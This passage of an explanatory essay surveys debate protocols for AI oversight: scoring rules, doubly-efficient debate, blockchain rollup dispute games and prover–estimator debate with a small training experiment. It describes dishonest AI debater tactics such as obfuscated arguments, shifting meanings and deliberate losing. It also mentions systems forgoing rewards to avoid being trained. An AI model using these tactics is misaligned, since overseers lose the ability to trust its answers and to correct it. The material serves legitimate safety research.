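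This is why the team doubted its instruction to treat conceded objections as probably sound. How much a judge can infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to react. If judges treat concessions as unimportant, debaters will concede false objections to save effort, and a concession will be weak evidence that an objection is sound. If judges treat concessions as damaging, debaters will fight even sound objections, and the few concessions they make will be strong evidence. The team had no instruction that it could show to be correct once debaters had adapted to it.

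Recursion payments reduce the problem but don't remove it. A debater must now pay to pursue a bad objection but can still raise one without paying, and the honest debater still has to decide whether to pay to answer it.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring each turn separately instead of the whole debate. A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive reply to the previous argument and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. The debater whose argument has just been defeated loses 2 points. After each turn, the debate may end at random.

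In the essay's example, a user asks what to do with a $100 bill. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other replies that the user might have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second system concedes, because a dishonest reply would probably lose it more than it gained.

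The 2-point penalty matters because the debate ends at random. Suppose a dishonest reply earns 1 point, the debate then ends with probability *p*, and otherwise the opponent refutes the reply. If the liar loses 1 point when refuted, the expected gain is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, so the liar always gains on average by trying for the last word. If the liar loses 2 points, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to end. At a 10% chance of ending, the liar gains 0.1 points on average under the first rule and loses 0.8 under the second.

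The penalty can also discourage an honest debater from refuting a lie. Ignoring the random ending, a refutation gains points on average only if the judge is more than twice as likely to accept it as to be fooled by a dishonest answer to it. With a 50% chance of convincing the judge and a 30% chance of then being unfairly refuted, the honest debater loses 0.1 points on average and does better to leave the lie unanswered. After a discussion with a reader, the author added a note conceding that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring. If a dishonest debater can keep producing convincing replies forever, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one under any of these scoring rules.

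A scheme that made honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent did would avoid some of this guessing about how others will behave. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for its own protocol, but nobody has published one for recursion payments.

Both ideas came up again in May 2026, in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. A researcher who had debated competitively recommended recursion payments to counter debaters who save an argument for the last speech, when nobody can answer it. If Bob says something badly wrong at the end, Alice can give up a little of her reward for another round and explain why it is wrong. The same researcher noted that when one side proposes an answer and the other criticises it, a debater has no reason to concede unless the rules give some reward for it.

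## Disputes over a program's execution: subclaims of fixed form, commitments and clocks

Most of the dishonest tactics described so far rely on debaters' freedom to choose their own subclaims. When the dispute is about what a computer program does, the debate rules can instead specify which subclaim a debater must state next, because a program's run is a sequence of exact states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule.

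### Halving a run of a million steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras open *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with a protocol in which debater A claims that a program gives a certain answer and debater B disputes it. Both debaters have the program and its input.

1. A states the program's complete state at the midpoint of the disputed run.
2. B picks the half that it considers wrong.
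3. That half becomes the disputed run, and A states its midpoint.
4. When only one step is left, the judge checks whether it follows the program's rules. The judge also checks that everything A has written is a possible state of the program.

A run of 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, comes down to a single step after 20 halvings.

Suppose the program counts the primes up to 1,048,576, one number per step. Its state is the number it has reached and the count so far. The correct total is 82,025, but A claims 82,026. In the first round, A has to give the count after 524,288 numbers, which should be 43,390. If A gives the correct count, the extra prime must come from the second half, and B picks the second half. If A gives 43,391, B picks the first. After 20 rounds, A might be left claiming that the count goes up by one at 700,005. The judge rules for B because 700,005 is divisible by 5.

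B finds the false half by running the program from the states A has given. This takes about a million steps in the first round, half a million in the second, and so on, for a total of about twice the length of the original run. An honest A needs to run the program only once. The honest debater provably always wins, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater needed unlimited power too.

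Some of the program's steps can be questions for a person. The intended tasks include drafting a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody can afford to have experts read every draft. A person has to answer at most one question per debate, however long the program runs.

### Why the tactics fail here

To use up the depth budget, a debater needs lopsided splits, such as the one that removed a single number from the range of primes in each round. Here A has to state the midpoint, so each round removes half of the remaining steps.

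A also can't make irrelevant subclaims, because A may only state a program state. A true remark about how common primes are, for example, isn't a legal move. If the run from the start to the midpoint is right, and so is the run from the midpoint to the end, then the whole run is right, so the debaters don't need a meta-question.

The disputed run gets shorter every round, so a debater can't loop back to an earlier question, and the number of rounds is known from the start. Recursion payments would therefore be unnecessary.

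A could still hide a false step among a million true ones, but B can run every step and find it.

The burden falls mainly on the judge, who has to read 20 complete states, or 20 million bits per dispute if the program's memory holds a million bits. The paper's variant with cross-examination, in which A writes out the whole run, avoids this.

### Judgments that vary, and answers without a program

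People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the second protocol lets human judgments be random. It goes through the program's steps in order, without halving. At each step, A states the probability that a person would say yes. Each debater then supplies a random number, and their sum is used to decide whether the debate treats the answer as yes or no. Neither debater can rig the result, because the sum is random as long as one of the numbers is. If B thinks a probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge puts that one question to human raters.

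In the researchers' example, A reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study and states a 75% probability that people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. B objects. A wins if close to 75% of the raters find the flaw. Otherwise, B wins.

Small errors can add up over a long execution. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and answers yes only if every reply is yes. If each reply has a 99.9% chance of being yes, the program says yes 37% of the time. At 99.8%, it says yes only 14% of the time. The proof therefore needs a limit, *K*, on how much the probability of the final answer can change relative to a small shift in all the reply probabilities. In this example *K* is at least 230.

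The number of judgments the raters must supply grows with the square of *K* but doesn't depend on the length of the run. Even with a *K* of 1, the constants in the written proof require about 20 million judgments, because A's probability has to be right to within a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked this theorem with proof-checking software, using somewhat different constants. The guarantee is weaker than in the first protocol. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure.

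The third case drops the assumption that someone has already written the program. A proposes its own solution with a step-by-step argument for it, and the "program" is the task of checking each step. This covers any argument that people could verify in full given enough time. The results are all mathematical, and a conference presentation lists experiments with language models as future work.

### A judge that can't afford to check

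Companies already run disputes of this kind, with money at stake. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep in agreement by repeating the same computations, which makes computing on it expensive. A rollup runs transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, such as Arbitrum or Optimism, a posted result stands unless someone disputes it in time. The judge is a smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum. It could settle any dispute by redoing the whole computation, but rollups exist to avoid that.

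The protocol that Arbitrum deployed in 2020 halves the run as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras do. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe it in *BoLD*. The defender, Daria, gives the program's state at the midpoint, and the challenger, Charlie, picks a half to dispute. They repeat this until one step remains, which Daria has to prove. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues note that this differs little from a design published in 2011.

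The contract can't read whole states, so Daria posts a short hash of each one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two states with the same hash, so posting it commits Daria to every bit of the state without showing any of them. In the last round, the contract needs only the small part of memory that the disputed step uses, and a proof that this part belongs to the hashed state.

Requiring debaters to commit to a hash of the program's state leaves no room for interpretation. In OpenAI's 2019 example of a long program, the dishonest debater could describe the halfway state vaguely because the judge couldn't read all of it. A hash is short enough for the judge to read, and it fixes the entire state. But someone has to compute the state before hashing it, so the rule works only for runs that a computer can finish. In theory, cross-examination doesn't have this limit.

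### Only one way to split a claim

Daria has committed only to the final state at first, so she can make up any midpoint she likes. If she is lying, she can choose which half will contain the error. BoLD, the protocol that replaced this one, requires a hash of the whole history from the start. (The name stands for Bounded Liquidity Delay.)

The history hash is the top of a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For a run of eight states, the top hash combines one hash for the first four states with one for the last four. To split a claim, a party submits these two hashes, and the contract checks that they combine into the hash already posted. The judge enforces this well-formedness rule by arithmetic. To pass the check with any other split, the party would need two different inputs with the same hash.

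The contract also rejects a split of a claim that nobody has contested or that someone has already split. When two histories start from the same state and then differ, splitting both leads to a dispute over exactly one pair of halves, either the first or the second.

In Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, a player who disagrees with a claim attacks it, which moves the dispute to an earlier part of the run. A player who agrees with a claim but thinks the error comes later defends it. Every move creates a claim one level deeper, and at the greatest depth the only move is to have the contract execute one instruction. The dispute first narrows to a single block of transactions and then to a single instruction within it.

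### Silence and the clock

A player who expects to lose might stop answering. Arbitrum's first protocol dealt with this by giving each player a chess clock, which ran while that player had to move. A player whose clock reached zero lost.

The clock has to give players generous time, because an attacker can sometimes keep an honest player's messages off Ethereum for a while. The honest moves take only a few hours, but Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week for such censorship. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the challenge period of the major optimistic rollups at roughly 7 days. As a result, everyone who withdraws money through a rollup's standard route waits about a week, even if nobody disputes anything.

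BoLD times claims instead of players. A claim earns credit while it has no rival. If someone splits it, its credit is its own uncontested time plus the smaller of the credits earned by its two halves. A single step gets unlimited credit once a party proves it. The first opening claim to reach a set threshold wins. The following example uses a threshold of seven days.

- **Day 0:** An honest party posts the correct claim.
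- **Day 2:** An attacker posts a rival. The correct claim has earned two days, and the honest party immediately splits it.
- **Day 3:** The attacker splits the rival claim. The two sides agree on the first half of the run and disagree on the second. The honest second half has earned one day, and the honest party immediately splits it as well.
- **Day 7:** The attacker hasn't moved again. The correct claim has earned 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 days and wins.

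The attacker gained nothing by delaying every move, because the correct claim earned time throughout, while the rival claim earned none because the correct claim was already there when the rival appeared. An attacker's claim earns time only while the honest side leaves it unanswered, so the threshold must be longer than any censorship the attacker can sustain.

### Losing on purpose

A clock limits the length of a single dispute but not the total length of a series. In Arbitrum's original system, each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with many identities could exploit this rule.

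An attacker uses one identity to post a false result. The attacker's other identities all back the correct result, then dispute the false one in turn and deliberately lose, each as slowly as possible, while honest parties wait for their turn. A single dispute can take two challenge periods, so *N* identities can cause a delay of about 2*N* periods. With ten identities and a one-week period, that is around 20 weeks, at a cost of ten deposits.

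Running every dispute at once would remove the queue, but each honest party would have to put down its own deposit and fight every attacker separately, because it couldn't tell which of the others backing the correct result were honest. Fifty honest parties and ten attackers would make 500 disputes. Arbitrum instead prevented the attack by letting only a chosen group of parties take part.

BoLD removes the advantage of losing on purpose by tying each claim to an execution history rather than to the person who posted it. Each claim can be split in only one legal way, so anyone who knows the correct history can make its next move. If an accomplice abandons the correct claim, an honest party can carry on from the same point. Honest parties together need only one deposit on the correct result, and all the disputes can run at once.

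According to Alvarez and colleagues, a BoLD dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many identities an attacker has. They compare this with Cartesi, a rival design that runs an elimination tournament among the claims. The table is based on eight hostile claims (eight hostile identities in the first row) and a one-week challenge period.

| Design | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Arbitrum's first protocol, one dispute at a time | about 16 weeks |
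| Cartesi, one level | 5 weeks |
| Cartesi, two levels | 16 weeks |
| BoLD | 2 weeks |

The comparison comes from the company that developed BoLD, and the two-level version of Cartesi is partly that company's own reconstruction. The table also leaves out an advantage of Cartesi. The honest side's transaction costs grow only with the logarithm of the number of hostile claims, whereas in BoLD they grow in proportion to that number.

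BoLD has been running on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, since February 12, 2025. Arbitrum says the longest withdrawal delay is now 14 days, seven to raise a dispute and seven to resolve it.

### A price on each move

Deposits discourage attackers from starting disputes they expect to lose. Optimism requires one for every move. By default, the deposit rises from 0.08 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at the top level to 60 ETH at level 73, and a dispute that goes all the way down ties up about 691 ETH. Whoever successfully counters a claim gets its deposit. If nobody does, the claimant gets it back.

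Unlike a recursion payment, a deposit comes back to a player who turns out to be right, so it can be large enough to hurt a liar.

Arbitrum bases its largest deposit on the harm a delay would do. In October 2024 its users had about $3.4 billion they might want to withdraw. At 5% interest a year, holding all of it for an extra week would cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum recommended a deposit of 3,600 ETH for posting a result, then worth about $9 million.

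BoLD requires further deposits because it settles disputes in levels to reduce computation. Hashing every state in a run of 2⁵⁵ steps would take too long, so the parties first compare only every 2²⁵th state and then examine the disputed stretch in detail. In practice BoLD uses three levels, and a challenger must add 555 ETH at the second and 79 ETH at the third. With these deposits, Arbitrum estimates that defenders need $1 for every $6.46 an attacker spends. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require an opening deposit of a million ETH.

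Optimism's players found a way to exploit the payouts even though every claim has a fixed form. If several claims counter the same claim, the reward goes to the one that points to the earliest part of the run. *Bond Incentives*, from the documentation of Base, another rollup, explains that this rule is meant to direct rewards to honest claims. But a player who has made a false claim can attack it from an earlier position and recover their own deposit. Optimism calls this attack a freeloader claim. It doesn't change the verdict, but the honest player loses the reward unless they answer it. Answering can mean taking over a clock that the dishonest player has already run down, so Optimism had to add extra time.

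### Criticism of the rollup games

BoLD's guarantee requires at least one honest party with enough money to answer every attack. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) warns that many malicious claimants can overwhelm an honest challenger, and names BoLD among recent attempts to deal with this. *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) proposes a tournament in which an honest party needs only a fixed amount of money at the start and pays for later rounds with its winnings from earlier ones. The tournament takes longer with more challengers, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of their number.

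All these games assume that at least one honest party checks every result and is ready to start a dispute. *Looking for Attention* (2025) questions this assumption because, when results are nearly always correct, checking them rarely pays and everyone can hope that someone else will do it. The article also cites Lee's *Hollow Victory* (2025), which analyzes how malicious proposers can exploit the checkers' incentives. Arbitrum acknowledges the free-riding problem and suggests that later versions of BoLD could test whether checkers are paying attention and reward them.

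Some rollups still let only designated parties make moves in a dispute. New chains built with Optimism's standard tools start this way, and Arbitrum worked in much the same way before BoLD.

### What doesn't carry over to natural language

Unlike a program, an argument about icebergs has no halfway state that exists independently of the debate, so a debater has to decide how to break it down and can do so in the wrong way. Some tasks in ordinary language come close to a program. In the caffeine review, both debaters can write down which studies they have accepted so far, because a researcher has already laid out the review as a series of steps.

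A contract that executes a single instruction always gives the same verdict, and the verdict is right unless the contract has a bug. That is why a proved step can earn unlimited credit and honest players can risk hundreds of ETH. But a person deciding whether three statements about floating ice support a conclusion will sometimes be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if human judges are consistently wrong about certain questions. A dishonest debater could then steer the debate towards those questions.

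The clocks depend on the same exactness, because only a legal move stops a player's clock and the contract can check whether a move is legal. In a natural-language debate, a dishonest debater can answer promptly without committing to anything, and the judge has to decide whether that counts as an answer.

Hashes work on text too, but they commit a debater only to the wording. A debater who had posted a hash of "its displacement increases" could still decide later whether "its" includes the air inside the iceberg.

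The honest side's knowledge is the hardest part of these disputes to reproduce in AI debate. Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation points out that a program's run is deterministic, so only one history is correct for anyone who runs the standard software. An honest player can therefore always find the false step by running the program. In the debate over RSA-2048, the honest debater has no practical way to compute which subclaim is false. Deposits would make matters worse there, because an honest debater who had to guess among 1,024 leaves would lose the deposit 1,023 times out of 1,024 and would soon stop challenging.

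Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by covering only computations that the honest debater can carry out and that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras ask whether a weaker condition would be enough, since a powerful AI system may reach answers by methods that nobody could write out for a person to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies how to verify such computations with one AI system instead of two, still lists obfuscated arguments among the limitations of debate.

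## Prover–estimator debate: a probability for every subclaim, in theory and in a first training test

In the debates described so far, an honest debater almost always loses to an obfuscated argument, even when it knows that some part of the argument is false. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover–estimator debate, a protocol that lets this debater do well just by stating its doubts accurately.

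The prover answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The estimator only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover also chooses which subclaim the next round is about, and it earns a reward by showing that the estimator's probability is wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw in the argument, the prover cannot show that the probability is wrong.

### How a round works

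1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The system draws a yes or a no at random with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover gets a small opening payment.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A fixed rule determines, for every combination of true and false subclaims, whether the claim holds.
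4. The estimator gives the subclaims probabilities one at a time. After each one, the system draws true or false with that probability, and the estimator takes the draws so far into account in its next probability.
5. The rule turns the draws into a verdict on the claim, worth 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the prover said "too low", it receives the verdict minus the estimator's probability. If it said "too high", it receives the probability minus the verdict. The estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
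6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about this one.

At the leaf, a human's judgement replaces the drawn verdict. Rewards grow by a constant factor each round, so the leaf has the largest reward.

Before the debate reaches the leaf, the payments test whether the estimator contradicts itself. For example, an estimator that gives a claim a 20% chance but accepts every subclaim needed to establish it loses money in step 5, even if no one knows whether the claim is true.

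### A false claim in four parts

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which, as in Barnes and Christiano's logic puzzle. The opening reward is worth up to 1/16, the reward in the round about the four subclaims has a weight of 1/4, and the reward at the leaf has full weight.

The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true. The draw comes out "no", so the prover gets no opening payment. The estimator then gives the first subclaim a 75% chance. As long as every draw comes out true, the second gets 67%, the third 50% and the fourth 0%. Once one comes out false, the rest get 100%. The draws therefore always contain exactly one false subclaim, so the verdict is always 0, as the estimator predicted, and the prover earns nothing.

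The prover now has to pick a subclaim for the human to judge. Each subclaim has a 75% chance of being true overall. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, so its average gain is zero. The average gain from saying "too high" is also zero.

(The rules as published in 2025 carry forward the probability that the estimator gave after seeing the earlier draws. After three draws of "true", that would be 0% for the fourth subclaim, although it is really true three times out of four, and the prover could profit by picking it. A revised proof uses the overall probability, as here.)

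The estimator never located the false subclaim. It only had to spread its doubt in a way that the prover couldn't improve on.

### A true claim that the estimator doubts

An honest prover should earn more than that. Suppose the main claim and all four subclaims are true, and the prover knows it. The table shows what the prover earns on average against an honest estimator and against two estimators that wrongly give the main claim a 20% chance.

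| Source of the payment | Honest estimator | Doubts the claim and the subclaims | Doubts the claim, accepts the subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening payment | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Round about the four subclaims | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Human judgement at the leaf | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.0625** | **0.2125** | **0.2125** |

The estimator in the middle column stays consistent by saying there is an 80% chance that exactly one subclaim is false, which gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true. The prover picks any subclaim, says "too low", and gains 0.2 when the human finds it true. The estimator in the last column avoids this loss by accepting all the subclaims, but then its 20% for the main claim looks absurd and it loses the same amount a round earlier.

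So by lying, the estimator saves 0.05 in the opening round but loses 0.2 later. For this to work, the stakes have to grow from round to round, because an estimator can delay agreeing with the truth, and the penalty when it finally has to agree must outweigh everything it gained before.

### What the estimator needs to know

If the prover in the first example secretly knew that one particular subclaim was true, it could pick that subclaim, say "too low" and gain 0.25 every time, four times what an honest prover earns from an honest estimator. The estimator can prevent this only if it also knows that the subclaim is true. It would then give that subclaim 100% and the other three 67% each.

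Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with a condition called indistinguishability. It compares two lists of answers to the prover's own subclaims, one containing the true answers and the other containing answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. The probabilities are good enough if the prover, averaged over many questions, can't tell the two kinds of list apart. They can still be far from the truth on any single question. In the example, a forecast of 75% for every subclaim passes, although each subclaim is either true or false.

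They prove that such an estimator exists for any prover and needs only a limited amount of computation beyond what the prover uses. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. Each step finds a test, built from the prover's strategy, that can tell the estimator's answers from the true ones, then adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. The process repeats until no such test is left. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is not very large.

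Nobody can run this procedure in practice because each adjustment requires the true answers, which the paper says would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

The proof also fixes the prover's strategy first and then builds an estimator for that strategy, as in a Stackelberg game, where one player leads and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should update the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against a well-prepared estimator.

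If the prover knows more than the estimator, the guarantee fails. Readers asked about this in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that summarizes the paper. The reply was that the protocol needs a way to ensure that the estimator knows what the prover knows. The two should be similar models, and the estimator should be able to see the prover's context or reasoning. A much stronger prover could navigate an argument in ways the estimator couldn't defend against.

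### What it costs to split a claim

In earlier forms of recursive debate, splitting claims more finely helped a dishonest debater. In prover–estimator debate, the prover's reward increases with the estimator's error, and finer splitting reduces that error.

If a false claim has ten subclaims and one of them is false, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true one, so the estimator is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, the estimator gives each part 99% and is off by 1 point. With *q* subclaims per split, the error is 1/*q* after one split and at most 1/*q*² after two. With a flaw hidden among 1,024 leaves, the estimator is off by about a tenth of a point.

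The estimator needs little computation when one of ten subclaims is false, because it only has to divide by ten. But subclaims can depend on each other in complicated ways, and the estimator in the proof has to keep track of all 2^*q* combinations of true and false for *q* subclaims. The 2025 limit on its size is proportional to *q* × 2^(2*q*), so going from four subclaims to eight raises the limit by a factor of 512. In the revised proof, the exponent is 3*q* and the factor is 8,192.

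Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, which keeps the estimator efficient in theory, but the constant can be enormous. In the 2025 theorem, *q* depends on how accurate the answers should be and how much longer the full argument is than the question. If the argument's length is the square of the question's length and the accuracy parameter is 0.1, *q* is on the order of 12,800, and 2 to the power of twice that is far beyond any computer. These figures are upper limits, and the paper leaves open whether an estimator could manage with much less.

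### Stability

An honest prover can count on its reward only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only small errors in the verdict on the main claim.

Suppose a true claim rests on a hundred subclaims, all of them necessary, and the payments are the same as before. The estimator can consistently say that the main claim is certainly false, that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true, and that exactly one of them is wrong. When the human finds the chosen subclaim true, the estimator loses 0.01. If it had told the truth, it would have lost the opening payment of 0.0625. The estimator therefore does better by rejecting every honest argument of this kind, and the honest prover earns almost as little as a liar.

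A claim that holds if more than half of its sixteen pieces of evidence are sound is much harder to dismiss. It fails only if at least eight pieces fail, so to call it 80% likely to be false, the estimator has to give the pieces an average chance of failing of at least 40%. If all sixteen pieces were necessary, a 5% doubt about each would be enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the sensitivity analysis researchers do when they combine many studies, leaving out one at a time to see whether the overall conclusion changes. A conclusion that depends on a single study is unstable. In their software example, a programmer who wants a reviewer to accept a large change supplies many tests, so that the reviewer can doubt any one of them and still believe the code works.

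The arguments that fail are mostly chains in which every step matters, such as long mathematical proofs. Some questions are also unstable by nature. One commenter on the post gave the example of whether the largest person alive is a man. The answer switches abruptly when the probability that a random man is larger than a random woman crosses 50%.

The exact definition has changed. In 2025 the paper required that if each subclaim's probability moved by less than ε, the conclusion's probability would move by less than a fraction of ε. The main theorem set that fraction at one half, so if every subclaim's probability moved by less than 10 percentage points, the conclusion's had to move by less than 5. A version dated July 2026 states that the original theorem contained an error, which came from this definition.

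The old definition did not cover doubts that come in groups, because it allowed only small errors at every step, even after an earlier piece of evidence had come out false. With the sixteen pieces of evidence, if the estimator doubts each one by 10% independently of the others, the chance that eight or more fail is below one in ten thousand. But the estimator can instead claim a 10% chance that the first eight all fail and another 10% chance that the last eight all fail. Each piece still has a 90% chance of being true, yet the conclusion is now off by 20 points.

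The revised definition counts them through a number ρ, the largest factor by which an error about a subclaim can grow when it reaches the claim above. For the sixteen pieces of evidence ρ is 2, and for a claim with *q* necessary parts it is *q*. The reward for an honest prover facing an honest estimator is a product with one factor of 1/ρ for each level of splitting and one more for the opening. The rewards in the four-part example come from this rule, with ρ equal to 4.

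Suppose a debate has five levels of splitting with sixteen subclaims each, which is about a million leaves. If the conclusion at each level needs only a majority of its subclaims, the honest prover earns 1/64 per debate. If it needs all of them, the prover earns about 1/17,000,000. A training signal that small takes roughly 17 million debates to show up, so in that case the protocol is little better than checking every leaf.

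Honest provers therefore want broad evidence, and so more subclaims per round, while the estimator's costs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

### Evidence that has to be independent

An unstable argument can sometimes be made stable by taking a majority vote over enough separate pieces of evidence for each question the human has to answer. This method goes back to John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it works for any argument that people could check in full, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent. The number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the depth of the debate.

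The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, their majority answer is right about 97% of the time, but if all three copied the same report, it is right only 90% of the time. A dishonest prover therefore has a reason to pass off one source as three.

The paper's claim that stability matters only for usefulness holds for the basic protocol, where a liar can't profit from an unstable argument. But once the debate uses voting to create stability, the safety of the answer depends on the evidence being independent, and the human judge has to establish that in some other way.

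### Returning no answer

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* builds on this protocol and treats instability as a mostly harmless limitation. For a question without a stable argument, the protocol "will simply return no answer", so it doesn't produce a false one. The sketch notes that the protocol would be of little use if this happened with a large share of the questions that matter. It leaves the box for evidence of stability empty.

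The published rules never return "no answer", because the prover always says yes or no. Someone has to infer from the rewards that the debate failed to settle the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers can check whether training has succeeded by seeing whether the prover's average reward reaches a known threshold. For a single question, developers could presumably repeat the debate many times and discard the answer if the prover's average reward was too low. But the guarantee against a lying prover covers only its average reward over many questions, so a high reward on one question is weaker evidence of honesty than a high average over many.

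A dishonest prover that muddies the argument until the protocol returns no answer earns about zero, no more than if the estimator had seen through the lie completely. An honest prover with a stable argument earns a small amount. In the older debates, a liar did better by forcing a draw than by losing.

The estimator is the debater with a reason to block an answer. As the hundred-part example shows, it earns more by rejecting an honest but unstable argument than by accepting it. If it rejects a stable argument, it loses more later.

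Two problems remain. When only unstable arguments support the truth, honest and dishonest provers both earn almost nothing, so training doesn't favor honesty. A system could also deliberately offer unstable arguments to keep a question unanswered, giving up a small reward. The safety-case sketch already has to rule out systems that deliberately pass up rewards to avoid being trained, and according to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to rule them out reliably.

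Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she explained that she had never doubted that a protocol could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was telling such arguments apart from honest ones that are just as long and delicate, such as a proof that a primality test works. People can follow that proof only as a long chain of steps, but a debater who understands the mathematics can quickly see whether any given step is right, and Barnes would like a protocol that could trust such a proof.

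The same discussion produced an idea for measuring how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would argue about whether a textbook proof, which they can see but the judge can't, uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking for errors wouldn't show which proof is in the textbook. The debaters would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

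### A claim that means two things

The estimator also has no defense against a prover that changes the meaning of a term from one subclaim to the next. The safety-case sketch notes that the protocol doesn't catch this. The protocol does hold the prover to consistent facts at the leaf, where a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the information for the human to judge, much like the saved copies in cross-examination.

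The iceberg argument would beat an honest estimator. The prover offers two subclaims, that the iceberg's displacement increases and that such an increase makes the water spill over. The estimator sees that no single meaning of "displacement" makes both true, so it gives each a 50% chance and says that exactly one is false. The prover then picks either one and says its probability is too low. A human who sees only that subclaim reads it in whichever way makes sense and accepts it, so the estimator loses 0.5 even though it spotted the ambiguity. The sketch expresses the hope that future protocols can combine prover–estimator debate with cross-examination.

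### Training two small models

Guan and Hou say they were the first to train language models in this protocol from start to finish. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave each a probability. The prover then picked one subclaim, and the debate continued until it reached a claim simple enough to check.

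Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, instead of human judges. These models checked each leaf several times and took a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations. After each one, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. This is a proper scoring rule, and an estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favors the better attempts in a batch. They also penalized the prover for moving away from the original model.

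Neither debater improved much. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations, stayed close to 0.6. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true, and if it was 60%, an estimator could match this accuracy by calling every subclaim true. The trained estimator's Brier score avoided some of the worst spikes seen in debates without training, but it still fluctuated.

The prover barely changed. Its average reward stayed mostly below zero, and the measured distance between its behavior and the original model's was almost flat. According to Guan and Hou, a frozen prover would probably have done about the same. The larger models did no better. Their Brier scores fluctuated, and their prover rewards were near zero. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

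In a sample debate by the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the subclaim at the leaf had no direct connection to the first one. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the whole passage.

### How the experiment differs from the theory

Several of the choices that Guan and Hou made take their experiment some distance from the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyzed.

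- **Checking:** In the original, a human judges only the leaf, and the payments before that test the estimator against its own earlier statements. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on subclaims that the larger models had marked true or false. If the judge could label subclaims like this, much of the reason for having a debate would disappear.
- **The prover's reward:** The original pays the prover for saying in which direction the estimator is wrong, with payments that grow each round. The experiment rewarded the prover for finding subclaims where the estimator was badly off and also for reaching correct final answers.
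- **The connection between claims:** In the theory, a fixed rule ties each claim to its subclaims. In the experiment the prover wrote whatever subclaims it liked, and nothing in the rules made them relevant.
- **Stability:** The majority vote at the leaf was meant to reflect the stability requirement. But stability is about how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and asking the same model the same question several times doesn't supply independent evidence.

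They did follow the advice to train the estimator more often than the prover, so the prover, which was also penalized for changing, got at most 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. Such a small model is unlikely to have learned a new way of arguing about long passages in that time.

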